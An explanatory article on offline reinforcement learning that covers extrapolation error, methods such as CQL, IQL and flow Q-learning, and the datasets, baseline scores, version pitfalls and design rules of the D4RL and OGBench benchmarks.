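# The D4RL and OGBench benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning: tasks, scores and what the scores show

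## Learning a policy from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. In the usual online form, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again, often for millions of steps. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions and gathers no new data while it trains. This suits fields where records are plentiful and experiments are expensive or dangerous. A hospital, for example, has years of treatment histories but cannot deploy a half-trained program on patients, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

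Researchers compare offline algorithms mainly on two public suites of simulated tasks. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides recordings of robots and vehicles, with rewards that measure success at particular tasks. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides similar recordings for goal-conditioned learning, but without rewards, and the policy must learn to reach any state a user specifies. For both suites, researchers train a policy on the recordings alone, run it in the simulator and report its score.

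### The vocabulary, in a corridor

A small robot moves along a corridor of three cells, with a charging dock just past cell 3. The robot's *state* is the cell it is in. Its *actions* are to roll forward, to wait and, in cell 3 only, to turn through a side door that opens onto a staircase. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, which is 1 if the robot has reached the dock and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the dock or at the foot of the stairs, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in that episode, here 1 or 0. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

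A robot that rolls straight to the dock and one that waits on the way both earn a return of 1. To favour the quicker one, learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted return from following a policy from that state onwards. With γ = 0.9, the policy that always rolls forward has a value of 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. A policy that waits once in each cell before moving reaches the dock three steps later, so its value in cell 1 is 0.59.

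The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In cell 3, if the robot always rolls forward afterwards, Q is 1 for rolling forward, 0.9 for waiting and 0 for the side door. If the robot knows Q for the best policy, it can act well without planning by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

Q-learning estimates that best Q from single steps of experience. A step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

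r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′.

For the step from cell 2 to cell 3, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct. The target includes the algorithm's own estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it is how the dock's reward affects the estimate for cell 1. In larger problems, a neural network called the critic produces the estimates. When actions are continuous, like the torques on a robot's joints, the algorithm can't check every possible action to find the maximum, so a second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the critic's highest estimate.

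### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Suppose the only data are a thousand recorded runs of a robot that sometimes waits and sometimes rolls forward, always ends at the dock and never opens the side door. Whatever produced the recordings is called the *behaviour policy*. Q-learning can still miss the best route, even though it appears many times in these data.

The critic outputs a value for every input, including the side door in cell 3, although no recording shows the robot taking it. Suppose this value is 5. The maximum over actions in cell 3 is then the side door's value, so the target for the step from cell 2 to cell 3 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of the correct 0.9. The target for the step from cell 1 to cell 2 then becomes 4.05 instead of 0.81. Waiting in cell 3 also has a target of 4.5, so the critic learns to rate it above rolling into the dock, which it correctly rates at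 1. The finished policy goes to cell 3, turns through the side door and falls down the stairs. Its return is 0, while the robot in the recordings got a return of 1 every time.

An estimate of −5 would have done no harm, because the maximum would not have selected it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same asymmetry, in which maximisation selects overestimates and bootstrapping then spreads them. The problem can also occur without a neural network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in a plain table of values, an untried action can keep a high random starting value, which the maximum may select.

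When learning online, the robot corrects the mistake by trying the door, falling, recording a reward of 0 and lowering its estimate. Offline, it cannot collect that recording, so the estimate is not corrected. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*, meaning unrealistic value estimates for combinations of state and action that the data do not cover. The most obvious cause is missing data. The error also arises when the sample is too small to represent a random environment, or when training concentrates on situations common in the data but the new policy meets different ones.

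Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG. They trained it offline on three datasets of a million steps each: the full experience of an earlier DDPG agent that had learned with heavy random noise on its actions, the experience of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time from the same data, and recordings of a trained expert. In all three cases the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The second case is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, and only one of them chose the actions. On the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions no expert would take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

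More data of the same kind does not fix this overestimation. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Returns were negative while the critic's estimates grew to very large positive numbers, and adding samples did not close the gap. The paper shows that the critic's error after training round k is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the largest error at the next state from round k − 1. Training never directly reduces the new error on actions outside the data, so that error keeps carrying into later rounds. The learning curve rises at first and then collapses, which Levine and colleagues call "unlearning".

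The severity of this problem depends on the recorded data. If the behaviour policy acts uniformly at random, the data cover the full range of actions, and a standard actor-critic algorithm can do very well without special precautions.

### How the algorithms stay near the data

All the remedies limit the influence of actions that the data do not support, and all have drawbacks. For example, a policy that must stay very close to the behaviour policy cannot improve on it much. *SMAC* (2026) sorts most current methods into three kinds: those that keep the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, those that restrict which actions enter the training targets, and those that lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

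Unlike these methods, behavioural cloning (BC) does not estimate values. It trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state and ignores rewards, so extrapolation error cannot arise in training. When the policy runs, however, a small copying error can lead to a state that is not in the recordings, where further errors are more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode's length.

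Several methods use a critic and keep the actor's actions close to the recorded ones. TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), makes one change to the actor's update in the online algorithm TD3, adding a cloning term that penalises distance from the recorded action. It matched the best offline methods of the time with less than half the computation. ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), extends TD3+BC with design choices from later work, such as deeper networks and a separate penalty inside the critic's targets.

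Flow Q-learning (FQL) belongs to the same family and addresses a weakness in it. Recorded data often contain several good ways of doing the same thing, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a simple policy that averages them drives into the obstacle. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) therefore clones the data with a flow policy, a generative model that turns random noise into an action through many small steps and can represent both routes. A second policy turns noise into an action in one step and is trained to minimise −Q(s, a) + α‖a − a_flow‖², where a_flow is the flow policy's action for the same noise. A larger α keeps the one-step policy closer to the flow policy. Only the one-step policy is trained to maximise value, which avoids training through all the flow policy's steps, a process that is unstable and computationally heavy.

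Conservative Q-learning (CQL), described in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), changes the critic instead. It adds a penalty during training so that the critic's estimates become a lower bound on the true values. In the corridor, the penalty would lower the estimate of 5 for the side door until rolling forward had the higher estimate.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), never evaluates the critic on unrecorded actions. It replaces the maximum in the target with an upper *expectile* of the Q-values of recorded actions. IQL fits this expectile, V(s), by minimising u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s), with weight τ when u is positive and 1 − τ when it is negative. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the mean of the Q-values. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate by V(s) counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size,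 and as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest Q-value among the recorded actions. IQL then extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression, a form of cloning that gives a recorded action more weight the higher its Q-value is relative to V(s).

The six goal-conditioned methods that Park and colleagues supply with OGBench reuse these ideas. The data contain no rewards, so the algorithms create them by picking a recorded state as the goal g and typically giving a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches it.

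- GCBC (goal-conditioned behavioural cloning) copies the recorded action and takes a later state of the same recording as the goal.
- GCIQL is IQL with the goal as an extra input to Q and V.
- GCIVL drops Q and fits only V(s, g), by the same expectile method. It cannot tell a good action from a lucky outcome, so it overestimates values in environments with randomness.
- HIQL learns GCIVL's value function and draws two policies from it. One proposes a subgoal some steps ahead and the other chooses actions to reach that subgoal.
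- QRL (quasimetric reinforcement learning) treats value as the negative of the shortest path length between two states. Its network obeys the triangle inequality by construction, and training pushes random pairs of states apart while it holds recorded neighbours one step from each other.
- CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning) trains a classifier to distinguish states that later followed (s, a) in the data from random states. The result measures how readily the behaviour policy reaches a goal, and CRL improves on that policy once, without bootstrapping.

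All five value-based methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. GCIVL and HIQL do this with advantage-weighted cloning. When actions are continuous, the other three maximise value with an added cloning term, as TD3+BC does.

### Why benchmarks pair recordings with a simulator

It is hard to estimate a new policy's score from recorded data, because the new policy takes actions that the behaviour policy seldom or never took. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the behaviour policy. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, so the estimate generally becomes less reliable as episodes get longer, and the longest OGBench tasks take about 3,000 steps. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy picks one of them 90% of the time,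 then after only 20 steps a million recorded episodes give an estimate about as precise as 50 episodes run with the new policy, by the usual rule of thumb for such weights.

Large datasets have not made the approach reliable in practice. Fu and colleagues cite the 2017 Criteo Ad Placement Challenge, which scored entries from logged data. Its dataset was larger than any before it, yet the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

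Trials on the real system would show how well a learned policy works, but they are hard to standardise and few laboratories have the money for them. Fu (2020), in a blog post also titled *D4RL*, observes that most research groups lack the means to test an algorithm on a real vehicle. A simulator gives everyone the same physics and as many test episodes as they want. Fu and colleagues present simulation as a compromise, and it is less realistic. For OGBench, Park and colleagues count control over the data as a further advantage, since they can vary the noise or coverage of a synthetic dataset and see what changes, which they could not do with a fixed set of human recordings. Simulation also lets researchers choose hyperparameters by online trials, which a hospital could not do.

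Before 2020, researchers typically built simulated benchmarks by training an agent online, stopping partway, and recording its behavior. They then tested whether an offline algorithm could use the recordings to outperform that agent on the same task. *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker and Levine, 2020) calls this setup artificial because it depends on the online training that offline learning is supposed to replace. Wu and colleagues also found in 2019 that results on such datasets did not distinguish newly proposed algorithms from simple baselines.

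The recordings probably explain this. One network can imitate another of the same type fairly easily, but a human demonstrator or a hand-written controller with memory may behave in ways the network cannot reproduce. The recorded agent was also already pursuing the task on which the new policy would be scored, so the new policy could score well by improving modestly on the agent's behavior, without stitching (joining parts of different recordings).

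*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single policy, and found that they performed worse than the policy that had produced the data. A version of BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues that allows only actions resembling the recorded ones, did best. Data of this kind could therefore reveal when a method ignored extrapolation error, but it was much less useful for choosing among methods that dealt with it. Published results were also difficult to compare because the papers of the time shared no evaluation protocol.

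## D4RL: its domains and datasets

D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) was a response to these shortcomings. Fu and colleagues listed properties that real recordings tend to have, then looked for simulators and ways of collecting data that would reproduce them. Their benchmark has 42 tasks in seven domains. Each task has a dataset, typically of a million recorded steps. Tasks in the same domain often share a simulator and differ only in who or what made the recording.

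### What makes recorded data difficult

Narrow datasets contain little variety in the actions taken in each state, because they come from a source such as a practised human or a fixed controller that does nearly the same thing every time. Extrapolation error is a particular danger with such data.

Undirected data are recorded during activity that had a purpose other than the task, such as a car driving around a town for weeks. Suppose the task is to get from A to C, and some recordings run from A to B while others run from B to C. No recording covers the whole trip, but a method capable of stitching can join the two halves at B.

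A sparse reward is given only on success. An online agent must find the reward by exploring and work out which of its earlier actions led to it. An offline agent does not explore, so a sparse-reward task tests only whether the algorithm can trace the reward back to the right actions.

Suboptimal data record mediocre behaviour, so a policy trained to imitate them will be mediocre too. Most earlier benchmarks already contained suboptimal data.

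The network may also be unable to reproduce the behaviour that produced the data. A controller following a remembered route may turn left at a junction on one trip and right on the next because its destination has changed. A network given only the junction as input then gets conflicting examples. A similar problem arises when the input lacks information, such as when a camera image leaves out something the recorded driver reacted to. Importance sampling and other corrections that need the probability of each recorded action become biased if they assume a behaviour policy without memory.

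Fu and colleagues also wanted realistic tasks, but they used only simulators that researchers already accepted. This ruled out recommender systems, whose available simulators used simplified users and had not yet had much scrutiny. The other gaps they list are environments with a lot of randomness (such as financial markets and healthcare), very large sets of possible actions, and whole fields such as finance and industrial control.

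### The seven domains

| Domain | What the policy controls | Reward | Source of the data | Steps per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | a ball in a flat maze | 1 for each step spent at a fixed goal | route planner with a hand-written controller | 1, 2 or 4 million |
| AntMaze | a four-legged robot with 8 joints, in a maze | 1 on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | the same planner, steering a trained walking policy | 1 million |
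| Gym-MuJoCo | the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d | mainly forward speed, at every step | agents at different stages of training | 100,930 to 2 million |
| Adroit | a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom | graded, by progress on the task | people, an imitation policy, or a trained expert | 5,000 to 1 million |
| FrankaKitchen | a robot arm with 9 degrees of freedom | 1 for each finished subtask, up to 4 | human demonstrations | 3,680 or 136,950 |
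| Flow | self-driving cars in simulated traffic | higher when traffic flows better | a model of human driving, or random accelerations | 1 million |
| CARLA | one car's steering, throttle and brake | for driving along a lane or through a town | hand-written driving controllers | 100,000 or 2 million |

Maze2D is the simplest test of stitching. To record the data, a planner picks a random goal and plots waypoints to it, and a controller pushes the ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball arrives, the planner picks another goal, so the recording is one long path through a series of random goals. According to D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide*, which lists the commands used to generate each dataset, a separate script then relabels the rewards. The three layouts are a small U-shaped maze ("umaze"), a medium maze and a large one.

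AntMaze keeps the maze layouts but replaces the ball with a walking robot, the "Ant". Its datasets differ in where the robot starts and where the planner sends it. In the plain umaze dataset, the ant always goes from the same start to the same goal. In the *diverse* datasets, both the start and the goal are random. In the *play* datasets, a person picked sets of starts and destinations by hand, and the destinations need not include the goal used in testing. There are six datasets: umaze, umaze-diverse, and play and diverse versions of the medium and large mazes.

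Gym-MuJoCo, named after a software library and a physics simulator, holds the kind of data that earlier papers used, and Fu and colleagues included it for consistency with them. They produced four kinds of recording for each robot:

- *Random* data come from a network with random, untrained weights.
- *Medium* data are a million steps from a partly trained SAC agent.
- *Medium-replay* data contain everything that agent experienced on its way to the medium level, including its early failures. These datasets are much smaller, about 200,000 steps for Hopper and 101,000 for each of the other two.
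- *Medium-expert* data mix medium and expert recordings in equal parts, two million steps in all.

The Adroit hand has to spin a pen to a target orientation, hammer a nail, open a door, or pick up a ball and move it. *Human* datasets contain 25 demonstrations per task, totaling from 5,000 steps for the pen to 11,310 for the hammer. *Expert* datasets come from a policy trained first to imitate the demonstrations and then improved by online reinforcement learning. *Cloned* datasets simulate the case where someone has a few demonstrations and wants more data. To make them, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed its recordings half and half with the originals. The reproducibility guide gives commands for the human and expert data but marks the cloned recipe "TODO". Fu and colleagues describe Adroit's reward as sparse, but their raw returns for the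 hammer task run from about −250 to over 16,000, so the reward is clearly not just a 1 for success.

In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm must bring a kitchen to a target state, for example with the microwave and a cabinet open, the kettle on the right burner and the light on. The D4RL paper describes three datasets for this domain. The *complete* dataset shows all the required subtasks in order, and should suit imitation. In *partial*, some recordings solve the whole task, so a method could succeed by finding and copying them. In *mixed*, no recording solves it, so the method has to assemble the solution from pieces. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer library that hosts regenerated D4RL data, describes *partial* and *mixed* the other way round. Anyone who cites a Kitchen score as evidence of stitching should therefore check which dataset lacks complete solutions.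 The D4RL paper's list of datasets also labels the Kitchen data as coming from a "policy", though its text says they are human demonstrations.

Flow and CARLA simulate driving rather than robots. In Flow, the policy controls some of the cars on a ring road or at a merge, and the goal is to keep all the traffic moving. The "controller" data come from the intelligent driver model, a hand-designed formula for how people accelerate and brake. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the policy's only input is a 48-by-48-pixel image from the driver's position. The two tasks are to follow a lane around a figure-of-eight road and to navigate a small town, with the town data coming from a controller that turned at random at junctions. The full town dataset takes more than 30 GB of memory, so Fu and colleagues ran their experiments on a sample of 100,000 steps.

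### The 2020 baseline results

Fu and colleagues ran nine offline methods, each with 3 seeds and 500,000 training steps, mostly with the default settings of published code. One was SAC trained offline without changes, which has no protection against extrapolation error. Another was behavioural cloning (BC), which needs none. BCQ, BEAR (the method of Kumar and colleagues) and two versions of BRAC keep the policy near the recorded actions. BRAC penalises departures from the data in either the actor (BRAC-p) or the critic (BRAC-v). The remaining three were CQL, AWR (a form of weighted cloning) and AlgaeDICE (which reweights the data). Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference policy or estimate gets 100. The table shows a selection of the results, and its last column covers all nine methods.

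| Task | BC | Offline SAC | BCQ | CQL | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 3.8 | 88.2 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 88.2 (offline SAC) |
| maze2d-large | 5.0 | −1.9 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 40.6 (BRAC-v) |
| antmaze-umaze | 65.0 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 74.0 | 78.9 (BCQ) |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 (CQL) |
| antmaze-large-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 (CQL) |
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 46.3 (BRAC-v) |
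| hopper-medium-replay | 11.8 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 (CQL) |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 6.4 | −0.1 | 57.5 | 111.0 | 111.0 (CQL) |
| pen-human | 34.4 | 6.3 | 68.9 | 37.5 | 68.9 (BCQ) |
| door-human | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 (CQL) |
| door-expert | 34.9 | 7.5 | 99.0 | 101.5 | 103.4 (BEAR) |
| kitchen-mixed | 47.5 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 51.0 | 51.0 (CQL) |
| carla-lane | 31.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 20.9 | 31.8 (BC) |
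| carla-town | −1.8 | −1.8 | 1.9 | −2.6 | 1.9 (AWR and BCQ) |

The methods did best on data from agents trained by reinforcement learning, the kind of data researchers had developed them on. Offline SAC, which has no protection against overvaluing actions missing from the data, never scored above 3.5 on the nine locomotion datasets other than random. On halfcheetah-random, where the actions vary widely, it reached 30.5, close to the best result, CQL's 35.4. Fu and colleagues report that, except on Hopper, most methods did about as well on medium-expert data, which adds expert recordings, as on medium data. CQL on Walker2d is a clear exception, with 111.0 on medium-expert against 79.2 on medium.

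Scores differed far more between methods in the mazes. Cloning reached 65 on plain antmaze-umaze because the recorded ant was walking from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the medium mazes, only CQL and BEAR scored above 0, and BEAR did so on just one dataset, with 8.0. On antmaze-large, CQL led with 15.8 (play) and 14.9 (diverse), BCQ got 6.7 and 2.2, and the other seven methods scored 0 on both datasets.

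Because the scores were so low, Fu and colleagues had to argue that the large mazes were solvable. Their stronger argument was coverage, since they showed that the ant had walked every corridor several times. They also showed that the data came from the same planner as in Maze2D, a domain they described as solvable by most methods. Their own results do not support that description well, since the best score on the large Maze2D task was 40.6.

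Most scores on Adroit were either very high or very low. On each expert dataset, at least one method scored above 100. On the human data for the hammer, door and ball tasks, the best scores were 4.4, 9.9 and 0.2, and no method scored above 2.1 on the cloned data for those tasks. Only the pen task gave middling scores. Across all eight human and cloned datasets, CQL's scores total 93.6 and cloning's total 93.9, so CQL did no better than cloning overall.

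In the kitchen, CQL scored highest on all three datasets, with 43.8, 49.8 and 51.0, or about two subtasks out of four. Its total was 144.6, against 115.1 for cloning. The gap probably has more to do with the cloning run than with CQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, which used the same version of the Kitchen data a year later, lists a total of 154.5 for cloning, ahead of CQL. That paper concludes that Kitchen and Adroit do little to distinguish reinforcement learning from imitation.

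Fu and colleagues also trained SAC online for comparison. It scored 0 on all the AntMaze tasks and about 0 on every Adroit task except pen, because it seldom found the reward by exploring. Offline methods did better on many of these tasks, and Fu and colleagues see this as a point in favour of learning from recorded data.

Some figures in the 2020 tables are doubtful, because the paper prints each result as both a normalised score and a raw return, and the two do not always match. CQL's normalised scores are 58.0 on hopper-medium and 79.2 on walker2d-medium, but its raw returns convert to about 79 and 58 respectively, so one table has the pair swapped. CQL also has the same raw return, 1227.3, on the medium-replay data for both Hopper and Walker2d. That return matches the printed normalised score for Walker2d (26.7), but for Hopper it converts to about 38, not the printed 48.6.

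The Flow results contain another likely swap, between two ring-road scores. Behavioral cloning scored −57.0 on data from the controller and 94.9 on data from random accelerations. The controller's own performance defines a score of 100, so the opposite order makes more sense. On the merging road, cloning scored 114.1 on the controller's data and −17.1 on the random data.

### Versions, and why their scores do not mix

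Dataset names end in a version number, as in hopper-medium-v0. Later in 2020 the project released v2 of the locomotion data, which corrected Hopper's performance and the stored joint positions and velocities, according to the project's notes (now hosted by the Farama Foundation). There was also a v1, and *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) reports that papers did not always state which of the three versions they used.

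Mixing scores from different dataset versions can reverse a result. Decision Transformer treats control as sequence prediction, generating actions meant to lead to a chosen return. Its paper tested it on v2 but took CQL's scores from the CQL paper, which used v0, as *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, Decision Transformer's v2 scores total 672.6. CQL's scores in the 2020 D4RL table total 575.2, which would put Decision Transformer 97 points ahead. When *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* ran CQL on v2, the total was 698.5, which is 26 points ahead of Decision Transformer.

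The later of those two CQL runs used a different implementation as well as different data. On hopper-medium-replay alone, CQL's score rose from 48.6 to 95.0. Even behavioral cloning, the simplest method, scored much higher in the later v2 comparison, with a total of 466.7 on these nine datasets, up from 287.3 in 2020.

D4RL numbers dataset versions separately for each domain. TensorFlow's catalogue lists v2 datasets for AntMaze, but many researchers kept using the older ones. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, reports locomotion on v2 and AntMaze on v0. Its AntMaze total for CQL, 303.6, is exactly the sum of the six scores in the 2020 table. Scores can be hard to trust even when the versions match. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports a failed attempt to reproduce CQL's published AntMaze results using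 the official code and settings plus a careful hyperparameter search.

The original datasets depend on unmaintained versions of the simulator software. Nobody can regenerate them exactly because their creators did not store the generation settings. The Farama Foundation has therefore moved the environments into its own packages and rebuilt much of the data in Minari. Younis and colleagues followed the original procedures with current software and stored the seeds and scripts so that others can repeat the process. The rebuilt data differ from the originals, as the Farama Foundation notes in Minari's documentation.

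Minari's D4RL collection has 31 datasets, covering AntMaze, Adroit, Kitchen, a new version of Maze2D called Point Maze, and a small grid world, but not Flow or CARLA. The locomotion datasets are in a separate collection, which the Minari team recorded from newly trained agents and sorted into simple, medium and expert levels.

Old and new scores do not compare, for different reasons in each domain:

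- In Point Maze, the policy receives its goal as an input and the reference returns are new, so a score there has no counterpart in the published Maze2D results.
- The new locomotion experts are stronger. HalfCheetah's earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's reference expert and Walker2d's earns 1.49 times, so a score of 100 requires more than it used to.
- AntMaze has a different maze implementation and new recordings. On antmaze-large-play, cloning scores 20.0 on the new data and AWAC, another method based on weighted cloning, scores 86.7. Both scored 0 on v0. Part of this rise may come from the reporting, since Younis and colleagues give the best checkpoint of each run, which they call optimistic.

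According to Farama Foundation's *Umaze* page, episodes in the rebuilt umaze data also continue after the ant reaches the goal, and it keeps collecting reward, whereas in the 2020 results an AntMaze return never exceeded 1. Minari numbers its own releases, so its antmaze/umaze-v2 is a different dataset from D4RL's antmaze-umaze-v2.

Some methods also fail on the rebuilt data. CQL scores 0.3 on the expert hammer dataset, down from 86.7 in 2020. Younis and colleagues used an existing library's settings without tuning them for the new data, and they present the results as a check that the datasets work, not as a ranking. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, chose Minari over the original release for their large comparison because people still maintain Minari. They warn that their scores may differ from older ones, for example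 for CQL on AntMaze.

### Which parts researchers use

Most researchers dropped Flow and CARLA early. Omi and colleagues find that evaluations usually cover the other five domains, which consist of mazes, simulated running and robot manipulation. According to the project's own notes, Flow "was never really used". Flow and CARLA contained all the traffic and driving tasks, and the only tasks in the 2020 suite where the policy works from camera images.

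Papers also use the remaining five domains unevenly. The locomotion tasks became the most common choice, although Fu and colleagues had included them mainly for continuity with the benchmarks they wanted to improve on. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls them relatively easy because the datasets usually contain many near-optimal recordings and the reward changes smoothly. Some papers reported only locomotion results. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues reviewed a range of methods in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025) and found that most had results only for locomotion and Adroit, not for the mazes designed to test stitching.

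Recent papers still make different selections:

| Paper (2026) | Locomotion | Maze2D | AntMaze | Adroit | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *GoldenStart* | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| *AdamO* | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The selections also differ within domains. *AdamO* (2026) uses the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert recordings and leaves out the random ones, a common choice that removes the least skilled data. *Less is More* (2026) leaves out Adroit's expert data and adds a fourth locomotion robot and two "ultra" mazes larger than antmaze-large, none of which were in the 2020 results. *GoldenStart* (2026) uses AntMaze as its main D4RL test and adds Adroit. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*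 (2026) has no Adroit results. Two papers can therefore both report a D4RL average and have only AntMaze in common.

Jackson and colleagues propose a fixed starting set of nine datasets on which current algorithms score well above zero. Three are locomotion datasets, each with a different robot and kind of data: hopper-medium, halfcheetah-medium-expert and walker2d-medium-replay. Three more are the human, cloned and expert datasets for the Adroit pen task, chosen because algorithms often score either zero or the maximum on the other Adroit tasks. For variety, they add kitchen-mixed, maze2d-large and antmaze-large-diverse.

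## OGBench: its environments, datasets and goals

Every D4RL dataset includes rewards, and in AntMaze the reward marks one fixed goal. Park and colleagues built OGBench (Offline Goal-Conditioned RL Benchmark) for a broader problem, in which a policy must learn to reach any recorded state from any other in as few steps as possible. Earlier papers on this problem often used D4RL's AntMaze and Kitchen and tested multi-goal policies on only the original goal, which can change how the methods rank.

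### The objective

The policy π(a | s, g) receives the current state s and a goal g. For every g, it should maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^t · δ_g(s_t), summed over the steps t of an episode.

If the environment has finitely many states, δ_g(s_t) is 1 when the robot is in state g at step t and 0 otherwise. For continuous states it is a Dirac delta, and Park and colleagues note that the formula then needs more careful mathematics. A test episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so reaching it at step t gives a discounted return of γ^t, which is higher for earlier arrivals.

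Long distances to the goal make it hard for a critic to detect progress. The usual training reward is −1 for every step until arrival, so a state d steps from the goal has a best possible value of −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is −63.4 at 100 steps, −99.3 at 500 and −99.996 at 1,000. One step of progress at a distance of 1,000 steps changes the value by about 0.00004, far less than a trained network's error. Park and colleagues raise γ to 0.995 for HumanoidMaze and most of the giant mazes, which raises that change to about 0.007.

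A goal in OGBench is a complete state, including the angle of every joint, so nobody has to tell the algorithm which parts of a state matter. Success depends only on the robot's position in the mazes (the ball's in AntSoccer) and on the objects in the robot arm tasks. OGBench also has "oraclerep" variants, where the goal contains only the relevant numbers, to help researchers find out whether a method fails at identifying the relevant parts of the goal or at reaching it.

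In ordinary offline learning, stitching helps when the recordings are suboptimal, but a goal-conditioned policy needs it even when every recording is optimal, because the user may ask for a combination that nobody recorded. For example, if each recording shows the arm moving one block, moving two blocks requires joining two recordings. Park and colleagues call this goal stitching.

### The design rules

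Park and colleagues wanted OGBench's tasks to be realistic and to lead to striking behaviour, such as a robot arm solving a puzzle after training on random button presses. They also wanted control over the data, so they published the scripts and exact commands behind every dataset. They kept computing requirements low, with a training run taking 2 to 5 hours on one A5000 graphics card, or 5 to 12 hours when the policy works from images. They also aimed for clean code with few dependencies.

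The remaining rule is that tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard, because a task that every method solves, or that none does, does not help distinguish good methods from bad ones. As a rule of thumb, each type of task should have at least one version that the best existing method solves 20 to 30% of the time. A score in that range shows that the data are sufficient for some success and leaves room for improvement.

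The published results meet this rule for most environments. HumanoidMaze, AntSoccer, Cube, Scene and Puzzle each have a dataset on which the best method scores 20–30%, and AntMaze has one in its image-based version. PointMaze has none, since the best method reaches at least 44% on all its datasets. Powderworld also has none, as the best score falls from 50% on its medium version to 4% on its hard one.

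For some tasks, Park and colleagues added harder versions that no method could solve, so that the benchmark would stay useful. They estimated how much data these versions would need from the amounts that were enough for the easier ones. Such an estimate is weaker evidence that a task can be solved than an occasional success by some method.

### The eight environments

| Environment | What the policy controls | Versions | Steps needed for the longest task | Recorded steps per dataset |
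|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | a point on a plane | medium, large, giant, teleport | 600 | 1 million |
| AntMaze | a four-legged robot with 8 joints | medium, large, giant, teleport | 1,000 | 1 or 5 million |
| HumanoidMaze | a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom | medium, large, giant | 3,000 | 2 or 4 million |
| AntSoccer | the four-legged robot, dribbling a ball | arena, medium | 1,000 | 1 or 4 million |
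| Cube | a robot arm that moves blocks | 1, 2, 3 or 4 blocks | 400 | 1 to 5 million |
| Scene | the same arm, with a drawer, a window, a block and two buttons | one | 400 | 1 million |
| Puzzle | the same arm, pressing buttons on a board | 3x3, 4x4, 4x5, 4x6 | 800 | 1 to 5 million |
| Powderworld | a brush on a 32-by-32 grid | easy, medium, hard | 100 | 1, 3 or 5 million |

By the same count, the longest task in D4RL's AntMaze takes about 400 steps.

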